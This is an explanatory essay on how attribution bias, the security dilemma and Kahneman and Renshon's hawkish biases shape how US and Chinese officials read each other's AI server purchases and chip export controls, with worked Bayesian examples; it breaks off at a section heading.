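# Attribution Bias and Hawkish Bias in How the United States and China Read Each Other's AI Investments

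## What is at issue when one country reads another's AI investments?

Attribution bias is a systematic error in explaining why someone acted as they did. Psychologists studied it in individuals, and political scientists applied the idea to governments. Governments tend to explain their own military and technological buildup by the threats they face, and a rival's by its aims and character. Hawkish bias is a wider category that includes any predictable error of judgment that raises suspicion or hostility, or lowers willingness to compromise, beyond what the evidence warrants. Both ideas are relevant to the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, because each government has to decide what the other's AI spending is for.

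Relations between the United States and China were unsettled in late 2026. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On November 16, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access to advanced chips through data centers in third countries (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the meeting as warm, but the two leaders left the disputes over AI chips open. They also did not extend a trade truce that expires in January 2027 (Chris Miller, 2026, *The chip war's next battleground*, The Straits Times).

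### One order of servers, three explanations

In November 2026 China Telecom, a state-owned telephone and internet carrier, was seeking bids for an estimated 5,248 AI servers, with contracts for up to five suppliers. The servers will go into "supernodes", clusters in which fast links join the chips of many servers into one large computing unit, to train large language models and answer many users' requests at once. Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, reports these details and treats the order as economic policy, in which a carrier builds capacity to meet growing demand for AI and gives Chinese chipmakers revenue for research. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at a Washington think tank, gives this view some outside support in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). He argues that Chinese leaders mostly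 want AI spread through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and care less than American laboratories do about building a system that can match humans at every mental task.

A government afraid of losing its foreign suppliers would place the same order as insurance. In June, China Telecom had already named the winners of a contract for 40,000 general-purpose servers, with a budget ceiling of 11.55 billion yuan (about $1.7 billion). *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance* (Liu, 2026) described the deal as part of a rapid replacement of US technology by state firms. Of the 40,000 servers, 28,000 belong to a family built around Huawei's processors. Since these were not AI servers, the wish to do without American suppliers evidently extends well beyond AI.

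A state may also be preparing for coercion, building computing power now so that it can threaten or fight with it later. Washington bars Nvidia's most powerful chips from China out of concern that they would advance Chinese AI and aid the Chinese military, according to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says (1)* (2026). An official with that concern could see several thousand AI servers at a state firm as capacity that the armed forces might borrow, particularly since China has a declared policy of military-civil fusion, under which its civilian economy and armed forces share technology and resources. The Global Times commentary mentions no military use, but a procurement notice probably wouldn't disclose one.

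More than one of these explanations can be true. The same cluster could serve a carrier's customers, protect the country against an embargo and run simulations for a general staff. The commentary in Global Times calls China's build-out "far from opaque" because companies publish their tenders. Those tenders do disclose quantities and performance requirements, but they don't settle what the computing is for. American spending is also open to interpretation. Chan, in the Brookings discussion, cited estimates that US technology companies will together spend a trillion dollars or more on data centers and computing equipment in 2027. A Chinese analyst could attribute that to commercial rivalry, fear of falling behind or a bid for dominance.

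### Chips, compute and dual use

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. *Compute* is the computing power these chips provide. Developers need a lot of it at once to train a model, then a steady supply to run the model for users, which is called inference. They can own the chips or rent them over the internet, so a US rule about data centers in other countries can hurt a laboratory in China.

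Export controls are legal limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls on chips. It requires licenses for some sales and keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that American firms cannot supply without government approval.

Chips and compute are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. The cluster that trains a program to find tumors in scans can train one to find missile launchers in satellite photographs. Military AI includes software that sifts intelligence, helps plan operations, steers drones, and attacks or defends networks, and most of it has a close civilian counterpart. Software that steers a delivery drone around obstacles, for example, could steer an armed one. R. David Edelman, a former White House cyber official, said in the Brookings discussion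 that AI also speeds up the development of hacking tools when it helps a badly staffed company repair its faulty code. Unlike an order for tanks, which have few civilian customers, an order for AI servers hardly narrows the buyer's possible motives, so observers infer them from what they already believe about the buyer.

### Situation, disposition, hawks and doves

A situational explanation attributes an act to the pressures and threats the actor faces, while a dispositional one attributes it to the actor's character, aims or ideology. "China Telecom is buying domestic servers because Washington may cut off foreign ones" is situational, and "It is buying them because the Communist Party wants to dominate Asia" is dispositional. Neither kind is inherently friendlier, since a wish to make a country richer is also a disposition, and a state that acts from fear can be dangerous. The American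 political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in *War and Misperception* (1988) that Germany's power, restlessness and paranoia before 1914 made it a menace even if it did not seek domination.

Jervis also noticed that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, decision-makers usually conclude that they misread its motives. They seldom conclude that they misread its situation, although Jervis thought it worth exploring whether that mistake is more common. Psychologists use the term "fundamental attribution error" for the general tendency to give too much weight to disposition when explaining other people's behavior.

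Hawks are advisers who favor coercion and are skeptical of concessions, while doves favor conciliation and look for opportunities for it. The terms describe the advice, and people with different beliefs can give the same advice. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds apply them to the American debate over chips. Their "tech hawks" would give up sales to China, and even accept somewhat slower American progress, to protect the US lead. Their "tech doves" would keep selling, partly for the revenue and partly because they hope China will be easier to influence if it depends on American chips. Seeking that influence is hardly conciliatory, and a tech dove may trust Beijing no more than a tech hawk does.

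### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm although neither wants to attack. John Herz named the dilemma in 1950. A year later the historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament, stressing that a government feels its own fear vividly but cannot fully grasp the fear it causes. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone except burglars. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, Britain called it an offensive weapon. Jervis judges the British half right, because the fleet was indeed an instrument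 against Britain, but the British overlooked that their own ships already held German colonies and commerce hostage.

Jervis sets out the logic with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, the best result for everyone. If one runs after a rabbit, those who stayed get nothing. Translated to arms, each state ranks four outcomes from best to worst: both hold back (*a*), it arms alone (*b*), both arm (*c*), the rival arms alone (*d*). Let *p* be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then the better bet only if

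*pa* + (1 − *p*)*d* > *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*, which means *p* > (*c* − *d*) / [(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)].

If a state values mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, mutual arming at 2 and restraint alone at 1, it will hold back only when it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the value of restraint alone drops from 1 to −7 and the others stay the same, the state must be more than 90 percent sure. It will then arm even when it is 85 percent sure that the rival will hold back, although it still likes mutual restraint best. This is why Jervis holds that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else.

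Much of the American disagreement over chips is about the size of *d*. Goujon and Reynolds of Rhodium Group trace it to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If fully automating that work gives the front-runner a decisive lead, coming second is a catastrophe, and even small doubts about China justify strict controls. If the effects arrive gradually, as the doves expect, the United States can safely wait and see. Jervis describes a similar split over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought disaster was almost certain if the Soviets built the bomb first.

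Suppose a state ranks arming alone above mutual restraint, so that *b* exceeds *a*. The game becomes the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round no amount of trust makes holding back worthwhile. This state arms to gain something, while the frightened state in the Stag Hunt arms because it doubts the other side. Their actions and purchase orders look the same from abroad.

In the Stag Hunt, competition can start without anyone making a psychological error. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, an article in the journal World Politics, treats the dilemma as the rational foundation for the idea that states seeking only security can drive each other into rivalry. It also credits Jervis with showing that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack is easier than defense and whether the two use different weapons, which is an open question for AI. Bias can add to the problem by pushing *p* below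 what the evidence supports.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis described two views of how a government should respond to a rival that is arming, each with its own theory of how wars start. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, compares them.

In the spiral model, one country makes the mistake of threatening or penalizing another, expecting it to behave better. The other country, frightened or angry, instead widens its aims or becomes readier to use force. The first country decides that its penalty was too mild and adds to it. Two countries with minor differences can come close to war this way.

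In the deterrence model, the mistake is to make concessions. One side gives ground and expects goodwill in return, but the other concludes that its threats worked and makes more of them. When the conceding side refuses to give any more ground, the other does not believe it, goes too far and sets off the war that the concessions were supposed to prevent. Jervis calls this the World War II model and the spiral model the World War I model, but he warns that neither war fits its model very well.

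| Policy | The rival arms mainly from fear | The rival arms to gain by force |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and restrictions | It feels surrounded and arms faster | It sees that aggression will not pay |
| Concessions and reassurance | Tension eases | It infers weakness and asks for more |

Each policy works in one column of the table and backfires in the other. Jervis therefore argues that supporters of the two models disagree less about theory than about a particular state's intentions. Two advisers can accept the whole table and still recommend opposite policies because they disagree about those intentions.

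Misreading the motive behind China Telecom's server order can lead to the wrong policy. If the order is insurance against American controls, tighter controls will produce more such orders and a stronger Chinese chip industry. Chan described something like this to Brookings, saying that the controls slow Chinese laboratories in the near term and have pushed China to rebuild the whole semiconductor supply chain at home. Edelman asked in the same discussion whether Washington had created a self-fulfilling prophecy, and conceded that no one may ever know. If the order is instead preparation for coercion, loosening the controls would give a hostile military better equipment and teach Beijing that pressure works.

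People who favor firmness sometimes present it as the cautious choice under uncertainty. Jervis quotes Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, who argued for building up arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions. America would need the weapons if the Soviets were aggressive and would only have wasted money if they were not. This argument leaves out the left-hand column of the table, where the buildup makes a frightened rival more dangerous. Doves can make the opposite mistake by treating a failed concession as nothing worse than a lost bargaining chip.

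The MIT OpenCourseWare handout adds that, apart from motive, concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, when its demands are illegitimate, and when the thing conceded adds to its power to take more. Compute plausibly meets the last condition, since chips sold today can train next year's models. This gives hawks an argument that does not rest entirely on distrust of Beijing's motives. The handout also notes that some aggressors do not see themselves as aggressors. Conciliation may be the safer course with them, because they will not think they have fooled the other side.

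A record of mutual retaliation doesn't settle which model applies either. In May 2019 the United States put the Chinese company Huawei and 70 of its affiliates on the Entity List, and China announced an "Unreliable Entity List" the same month. *The US-China Security Dilemma* (Tiong and Li, RSIS, 2023) presents this exchange as an example of the security dilemma, with each side calling its own step defensive. That may well be right, but Jervis points out that the United States and Japan also traded escalating threats through the 1930s, and that escalation mostly revealed an existing conflict. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance. Van Jackson, a former Pentagon strategist who wants officials to take the security dilemma far more seriously, admitted that he worries about whether China and the United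 States really have defensive intentions (*How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, Security in Context, 2023).

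## Why do people see their own buildup as defensive and a rival's as aggressive?

The security dilemma can set two frightened states against each other even if both reason well. Psychologists have described two mistakes that would make it worse. People give too little weight to the pressures on others, and they assume that others can see the pressures they themselves face. A government that makes both mistakes will regard its own computing clusters as an obvious precaution and suspect that its rival is building so many for aggressive reasons.

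### The Castro essays

The best-known evidence that people neglect someone else's circumstances comes from students at Duke University who read about Fidel Castro. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 of them an exam answer of about 200 words on Castro's Cuba, supposedly by a student at another university. Some answers defended Castro and others attacked him. The exam question above the answer either let the writer pick a side or told the writer which side to take. The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). Their average estimates were:

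| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| The writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| The instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 |

The two figures in the bottom row are 21 points apart, which suggests that readers thought even an assigned essay revealed something about its writer. They did make some allowance for the assignment, since the gap was 42 points when the writer had a choice.

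Later accounts sometimes understate how much assigning the writer's position mattered. In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon apply the experiment to international conflict and call the difference between the chosen and assigned conditions "minor". That fits the anti-Castro essays, where the assignment moved the estimate by 5.5 points, but it moved the estimate for the pro-Castro essays by 15.5. Jones and Harris concluded only that people take constraints into account and perhaps don't give them enough weight. By the same reasoning, an American analyst reading a Chinese procurement notice will probably remember that export controls exist but allow for them too little.

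Jones and Harris ran a second experiment with 97 more students to check whether some readers had missed the instructions. The new cover story presented the text as the opening speech for a college debate and said the team's adviser had assigned the side. Readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech understood the constraint, rating the debater's freedom of choice at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. The estimates for assigned speeches were still 41.3 and 23.7, much as before. Some readers had just written an assigned speech themselves, but this made no systematic difference. A third experiment used recorded speeches about racial segregation, and listeners heard the speaker receive a list of ready-made arguments. The content of the speech still swayed their estimates. *Possible Explanations*, a teaching page from Carleton College, adds that researchers replicated the effect for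 more than 30 years and that it does not depend on Castro as the topic.

The readers disagreed most about the assigned pro-Castro essay. Some took it nearly at face value, while others dismissed it almost entirely. In each of the first two experiments, readers who were less opposed to Castro tended to think the writer was too, as if they had fallen back on their own views when the evidence was ambiguous. The groups had only seven to ten people, so this is at most a hint, but it is relevant because a dual-use purchase under an embargo is also ambiguous evidence.

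Lee Ross, a psychologist at Stanford, named the tendency the fundamental attribution error in 1977. Others call it correspondence bias, because the observer infers a trait that corresponds to the act. Psychologists still disagree about the cause, and Kahneman and Renshon describe two candidates. One is anchoring, in which an observer who hears a foreign leader threaten military action first assumes the leader is belligerent, then adjusts too little for the leader's circumstances. The other is that behavior is more vivid than the circumstances behind it. Satellite photographs and company accounts show a new data center, but not whether the country built it because it feared losing its suppliers. Even students who had studied the error went on making it.

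### When the actor is an adversary

Readers of the Castro essays were judging strangers with whom they had no quarrel, whereas governments watch rivals for years, though more time to think about a rival may not make their judgments more accurate. Kahneman and Renshon cite an experiment from 1994 in which Roderick Kramer asked some players of a computer game to spend several minutes imagining the other players' motives, intentions and strategies. Those players became more suspicious of their partners and, in line with earlier research, more confident in their mistaken judgments. They were imagining motives rather than collecting evidence about them, so the experiment doesn't show that studying a rival is unhelpful. But it suggests that an analyst with plenty of time and little new evidence may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

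More importantly, dislike changes which acts people attribute to character. In research that Dennis Regan and colleagues published in 1974, people attributed good acts by those they liked and bad acts by those they disliked to character. They attributed acts that didn't fit their expectations to passing circumstances. The fundamental attribution error therefore reverses when a distrusted actor does something good. Daniel Heradstveit found the same pattern in interviews with political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria, who attributed an adversary's hostile acts to its nature and its friendly acts to its situation. However, *Attribution Theory and Arab Images of the Gulf-War* (Heradstveit and Bonham, 1996) reports that the explanations Arab elites gave in interviews after the 1991 Gulf War fitted the theory in aggregate but supported it only partially.

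In a dispute over technology, the reversal would lead American hawks to see tighter Chinese controls on a material that American firms need as evidence of Beijing's character, and a suspension of those controls as a sign that China's economy is in trouble. Kahneman and Renshon point out that the hawk's position then looks justified whether or not the opponent yields. Something similar seems to have happened after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022 and China responded with military maneuvers and missile launches. Abbe (2026) recounts in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph, that American leaders later noticed that each side had read too much into the other's actions and too little into its restraint.

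Abbe also describes how explaining people's behavior by their convictions led directly to a bad policy. In 2003 the American-led authority in Iraq assumed that senior members of the Baath Party were true believers loyal to Saddam Hussein, and purged them. The purge made a stable transition much harder. Abbe warns that Americans could make the same mistake about Chinese soldiers, some of whom may join the Communist Party mainly to get ahead.

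Dispositional explanations can still be right. Kahneman and Renshon accept that antagonists often are hostile, and they wish more politicians in the 1930s had attributed Hitler's actions to his character instead of excusing them as a product of the Treaty of Versailles. But they argue that leaders draw such conclusions more often than a knowledgeable outsider would. They also admit that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision, and that the experiments they rely on did not involve conflict.

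Dispositional explanations may hurt the chances of compromise less when people think that dispositions can change. *Implicit theories block negative attributions* reports two experiments on Israelis' attitudes to Arabs. The researchers led some participants to think of traits as malleable and others to think of them as fixed. Participants with the malleable view stayed tolerant and willing to compromise for peace, even when the researchers steered them toward dispositional explanations. Participants with the fixed view were less tolerant and less willing to compromise, but only when dispositional explanations were prominent. A government could think that its rival wants dominance and still negotiate, provided it also thinks that the rival's leaders might come to want something else.

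### How one's own side looks from outside

People know their own fears directly and overestimate how well others can see them, an error psychologists call the illusion of transparency. Kahneman and Renshon summarize several demonstrations by Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and others. Players in a lying game thought their lies were more obvious than they were. Witnesses to a staged emergency were sure their concern showed when it didn't. Negotiators overestimated how well the other side understood their preferences, even when they had a reason to keep those preferences secret.

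A government that believes its peaceful aims are obvious will see little need to reassure anyone. If a rival then arms in response and says it is afraid, the government may take this as a pretext, because it sees no reason for fear. The illusion that its aims are obvious can therefore feed the attribution error by leading the government to dismiss fear, the most innocent explanation for the rival's buildup, without considering it.

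Kahneman and Renshon use the Korean War as their historical example. In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces drove north toward the Yalu River, on the border between North Korea and China. Washington did not mean to invade China, and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later wrote as if China's leaders must have known this. China had warned that it would intervene if any but South Korean forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. It then sent almost 800,000 troops, who at one point pushed the Americans and South Koreans well south of Seoul.

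The illusion of transparency explains Washington's surprise in this example better than it explains Beijing's decision to fight. The American advance into North Korea would have destroyed a communist state on China's border and brought an American army there, which Chinese leaders could have found intolerable even if they understood American intentions perfectly. Likewise, even if the United States honestly assured China that its chip controls were defensive, and China understood this, Chinese laboratories would still lose access to the chips.

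When both sides make these mistakes, their pictures of each other begin to match. The American social psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner noticed this when he visited the Soviet Union, and in 1961 he called it a "mirror image". The Russians' distorted picture of America resembled the American picture of Russia. Each side interpreted the other's acts as hostile and sometimes missed shared interests. Bronfenbrenner worried that such beliefs would become self-fulfilling.

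Abbe finds a similar pattern today. American and Chinese officials each describe the other country as expansionist and escalatory, and each accuses the other of exploiting third countries. The American term for China is the "pacing threat", and the Chinese term for the United States is the "strong enemy". Abbe also repeats Jervis's example of the double standard. During a 1967 truce in Vietnam, American policymakers took the presence of North Vietnamese forces in the south as a sign of continued aggression. The United States was sending in more of its own troops and supplies at the time, but the policymakers didn't acknowledge that Hanoi could see this as aggression too.

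If two countries hold mirror-image views, each calling itself defensive and the other aggressive, at least one is wrong, but the mirror image alone doesn't show which one, or whether both are. Both are wrong if both countries are defensive or both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, the other is right. Bronfenbrenner relied on what he observed on a visit, and those observations could much more easily establish that the two views mirrored each other than whether either was accurate.

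### Do people explain themselves differently from others?

Textbooks usually combine these findings into one general law, the actor-observer asymmetry. Edward Jones, who also worked on the Castro experiments, and Richard Nisbett proposed in 1972 that people tend to explain their own actions by the situation, while observers tend to explain the same actions by stable dispositions. If the asymmetry were as strong as its reputation suggests, it would explain why a government sees its own buildup as defensive and a rival's as aggressive.

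In 2006, the psychologist Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies of the actor–observer asymmetry. The average effect was close to zero, between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations depending on the statistical model and the measure, and correcting for unpublished null results brought it to zero. For decades, researchers had cited a handful of supporting studies and overlooked a large number that found no effect or the opposite one. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) reports six new studies that did not find the classic asymmetry, even under conditions chosen to favor it.

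However, the average of zero combines an asymmetry for negative events with the reverse for positive events. People explained their own bad outcomes by circumstances and other people's by character, and did the opposite with good outcomes. The asymmetry was also larger, at 0.32, in the 20 studies that let people explain behavior in their own words instead of filling in rating scales.

A rival's arms buildup is a bad event for the country watching it, so the narrower finding about bad events applies here. It suggests that the double standard comes more from favoritism toward oneself than from a general blindness to situations. It does not undermine the Castro result, because Jones and Harris compared readers who knew about a constraint with readers who knew there was none, and never asked the writers to explain themselves.

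Malle and colleagues found that actors and observers do differ, but in other ways. People can explain a deliberate act by giving the actor's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires on which the actor decided, or by giving the background to those reasons, such as upbringing, culture or personality, which the actor need not have thought about. Saying that a carrier bought Chinese servers because it expected to lose its American suppliers gives a reason, while saying that it bought them because state firms behave that way gives background. People explaining their own acts offer more reasons than observers do, and observers offer more background. The reasons people give for their own acts are also more often beliefs ("foreign chips may stop coming"), while the reasons observers give are more often desires ("they want supremacy").

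This describes much writing about foreign governments better than the contrast between situation and disposition does. An analyst can mention plenty of circumstances, such as China's political system or America's election calendar, without reconstructing what the decision-makers thought they were doing. Beliefs are the most useful part of such a reconstruction because they show decision-makers as people who respond to evidence and might act differently if it changed.

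### Do Chinese and American observers make the same mistakes?

The students in the Castro experiments were American, and Abbe reviews many studies in which East Asian observers gave more weight to situations. Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared news coverage of murders and found that American reports focused on the killer's personality and attitudes, while Chinese reports included more about the circumstances. Ara Norenzayan and colleagues asked Americans and Koreans whether someone who had been helpful in the past would help again in a new situation, where helping might mean missing another commitment. The Koreans considered both the person's record and the new situation, while the Americans tended to disregard the situation. Abbe concludes that East Asian observers have a clear advantage in understanding other people's behavior.

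If that held for officials, Beijing would make fewer attribution errors about Washington than Washington makes about Beijing, but there are reasons to doubt it. One study that Abbe cites gave Americans and Chinese the same 12 cognitive tasks under standard conditions and found very few differences. *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions* (Jennings, 2010) also lists repetitions of the essay experiment in East Asia, some of which found a difference from Americans and some of which did not. It suggests that part of the difference might come from what participants assumed beforehand about the spread of opinion.

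Chi-yue Chiu and colleagues studied people with a strong need for closure, which is the wish to reach a firm conclusion quickly and keep it. This need led American participants to explain behavior by the dispositions of individuals, while it led Chinese participants to explain it by the dispositions of groups. Fatigue and time pressure both strengthen the need for closure, and both are common in crises. Since governments, armies and political parties are groups, a hurried analyst in Beijing may be as ready as one in Washington to attribute the other side's actions to its disposition.

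### A worked example

Whether any of these judgments is an error depends on what the observer believed beforehand and how strong the observer thinks the pressure was. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, accounts for both, and Jennings applies it to the Castro essays. An assigned essay is no evidence of its writer's views only if the instructor ignored those views when assigning sides and the assignment was equally compelling for supporters and opponents of Castro. Readers don't seem to believe that it was equally compelling. They expect reluctant writers to compromise. On a scale from −2 (firmly against Castro) to +2 (firmly for him), a writer at −2 who is assigned a +2 essay might produce something near 0, while a genuine supporter would produce the full +2. A reader with this expectation is right to treat a wholehearted assigned essay as some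 evidence of sincerity.

With assumptions of this kind, Jennings reproduces the pattern in the Castro ratings and the average ratings of 127 new students. The second match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jennings tried several values for the strength of the assignment and kept the one that fit. Still, the calculation suggests that any mistake is probably in the readers' assumptions rather than their logic. Other researchers have compared readers' guesses with the views assigned writers privately report, and found that the guesses lean too far toward the position argued in the essay.

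The same arithmetic works for a rival's buildup. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for China or the United States. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the rival has aggressive aims and a 70 percent chance that it is merely insecure. An aggressive state would build up with a probability of 95 percent. An insecure one would do so with a probability of 80 percent, because it is afraid. The analyst now sees a buildup. The chance that the rival is aggressive becomes

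(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 34 percent.

The buildup barely changes the estimate, because a defensive state and an aggressive one would probably both have built up. Three independent observations of this kind raise the estimate to 42 percent.

A second analyst starts from the same 30 percent chance of aggressive aims but neglects the rival's situation, and so thinks a merely insecure state would build up only 20 percent of the time. One buildup then raises the chance of aggressive aims to 67 percent, and three raise it to 98 percent. The two analysts agree about how aggressive states behave. The first is mildly concerned and the second nearly certain only because they disagree about how often an insecure state would build up.

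| | Chance that an insecure state builds up | After one buildup | After three buildups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who allows for the situation | 80% | 34% | 42% |
| Analyst who neglects it | 20% | 67% | 98% |

The figures in the right-hand column are valid only if the observations are independent, and real ones often aren't. China Telecom's orders of June and November 2026, for example, may both have followed from one policy of buying Chinese equipment, which would make them closer to one observation than two. A high figure also doesn't prove that the analyst made a mistake, because an analyst who began at 70 percent and fully accounted for the rival's situation would still reach 80 percent after three buildups.

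Suppose the rival shows restraint instead. The first analyst assumes an aggressive state would do this 5 percent of the time and an insecure one 20 percent, so the estimate that the rival is aggressive should fall from 30 percent to about 10 percent. An analyst who dismisses the restraint as forced would leave the estimate at 30 percent.

That dismissal is hard to reconcile with the second analyst's view of buildups. If an insecure state builds up only 20 percent of the time, it holds back the other 80 percent, so restraint should cut the estimate from 30 percent to about 3 percent. To stay at 30, the analyst has to believe that both kinds of state are equally likely to hold back. But then they are also equally likely to build up, so a buildup can't help show which kind of state the rival is.

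People who explain each event as it happens may not notice the contradiction, and their suspicion can then only rise. On the first analyst's figures, after two buildups and one act of restraint, suspicion would be 13 percent for someone who counts all three events, but 38 percent for someone who counts the buildups and dismisses the restraint.

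## Which other biases are said to favor hawkish advice, and does the list hold up?

Neglecting a rival's situation is one of several errors that may tilt a government toward confrontation. In *Why Hawks Win*, a 2007 article in *Foreign Policy*, Kahneman and Renshon wrote that they had listed the biases psychologists uncovered over 40 years and found that every one favored hawks. They concluded that leaders who hear hawks and doves argue will tend to find the hawks "more persuasive than they deserve to be", but they did not conclude that hawks are wrong.

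Kahneman and Renshon expanded the argument in a 2009 book chapter and restated it in 2017. The chapter's standard for how much weight a hawk's advice deserves is the judgment of a knowledgeable observer with no stake in the conflict. Biased leaders will choose hawkish policies more often than that observer would advise, though some of those policies will turn out to be right.

Kahneman and Renshon also distinguish bias from caution. They think it perfectly reasonable to demand much better than even odds before accepting a dangerous adversary's promise. American officials might, for example, prudently decide to sign a limit on military AI only if they are at least 80 percent sure China would honor it. If the evidence supports 85 percent but bias leads the officials to estimate 65, they will reject an agreement that meets their own standard.

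### The seven biases

The chapter covers seven biases:

| Bias | The error | Claimed advantage for hawks |
|---|---|---|
| Positive illusions | Overrating one's own abilities, control and prospects | War looks winnable and compromise unnecessary |
| Fundamental attribution error | Giving too much weight to disposition when explaining others | A rival's hostile acts seem to reveal its nature |
| Illusion of transparency | Overestimating how plainly others can see one's intentions | Reassuring the rival seems pointless |
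| Loss aversion | Giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size | A fair exchange of concessions looks like a bad deal |
| Risk seeking in losses | Preferring a gamble to a sure loss | The losing side fights on |
| Pseudo-certainty | Treating an outcome as certain when it is certain only if an uncertain earlier event occurs | Preparing for war crowds out preventing it |
| Reactive devaluation | Valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it | The adversary's offers look worthless |

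Kahneman and Renshon base their claim about positive illusions partly on a war game in which Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues had people lead fictional countries. Players generally overrated their chances, and those who attacked without provocation were especially overconfident, although this effect was statistically significant only for men. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that national security officials are overconfident too. But overconfidence in a judgment helps hawks only when the judgment is hawkish, and an official can also be too sure that China will never attack Taiwan.

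### Loss aversion

Most people turn down a coin toss that would either cost them $100 or win them $200, even though they would gain $50 on average. Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky explained this in 1979 with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, usually what they have now, and they feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

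Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler demonstrated the effect with coffee mugs. They gave mugs to half of a class and asked the owners for the lowest price they would accept. They asked the other students how much money they would find as attractive as a mug. Both groups faced the same choice, since everyone would go home with either a mug or cash. The owners valued the mug at $7.12 and the others at $3.50.

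In a negotiation, each side counts its own concessions as losses and the other side's as gains. Kahneman and Renshon give the example of two countries that each cut their arsenals by 10 percent. If losses count double, each country feels that it gave up 20 percent and got 10. An agreement to license more American chips in return for easier Chinese exports of some industrial material would face the same difficulty. Even if the exchange were balanced, hawks in both capitals could argue convincingly that their side was giving up too much.

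The reference point can differ between the two sides. People get used to a gain almost at once, as the mug owners did, but adjust slowly to a loss. Kahneman and Renshon apply this to captured territory, where the winner soon regards the land as its own but the loser has not accepted losing it. A technological lead could work the same way. American officials may come to see the lead that export controls give them as normal, while Chinese firms still compare their position with the days when they could buy the best chips. Washington would then see relaxing the controls as a loss, while Beijing would see it as getting back something it was already owed.

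Fear of betrayal makes concessions even harder, because people expect to regret trusting an opponent who then exploits them. In Jervis's Stag Hunt, being exploited is outcome *d*, where a government holds back while its rival arms. If loss aversion makes *d* look worse than it is, a government will demand more trust than it needs before it holds back.

People don't show loss aversion for goods they hold only to exchange, and experienced traders of sports memorabilia show little of it even for things they own. The first exception applies to trade disputes. An official who imposed a chip restriction in order to bargain it away should find it easier to give up than one who considers it part of the national defense. Because good negotiators pretend that every concession is painful, outsiders will struggle to tell these officials apart.

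### Risk seeking in losses

People usually avoid risk when they stand to gain. A large majority prefer a sure $850 to a 90 percent chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $900 on average. Losses reverse the preference. Kahneman and Renshon describe a choice between a sure loss of $900 and a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000. A large majority gamble, although the average loss is the same. In their 2007 article, the sure loss was $890, and they reported the same preference even though the gamble was $10 worse on average.

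They give two reasons. First, another $100 adds little pain for someone who already expects to lose $900. Second, people give extra weight to certainty, so a sure loss feels much worse than a very likely one. In Russian roulette, for example, most people would pay more to remove the only bullet than to reduce four bullets to three, although the risk of death falls by the same amount.

Reluctance to accept a sure loss could explain why governments continue wars they are losing. The 2007 article mentions Vietnam and the war then under way in Iraq, where withdrawal meant accepting such a loss. Leaders also have a motive to keep fighting that involves no error in judgment. Defeat may ruin them whenever it comes, so they lose little by delaying it, while their citizens suffer through a longer war.

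In AI policy, a president told that China was certain to catch up under the existing rules might choose a near-total embargo with a small chance of preserving the American lead, even if it would more likely speed up China's own chip industry. A Chinese leader who believed that the controls guaranteed permanent inferiority might gamble on harsh retaliation. Both examples favor hawks because the hawk offers a gamble as the alternative to a sure loss. If a hawk proposed managing a slow decline and a dove proposed a risky grand bargain with Beijing, the same bias would help the dove. In most of Kahneman and Renshon's cases, settling is the sure loss and fighting on is the gamble.

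### Pseudo-certainty

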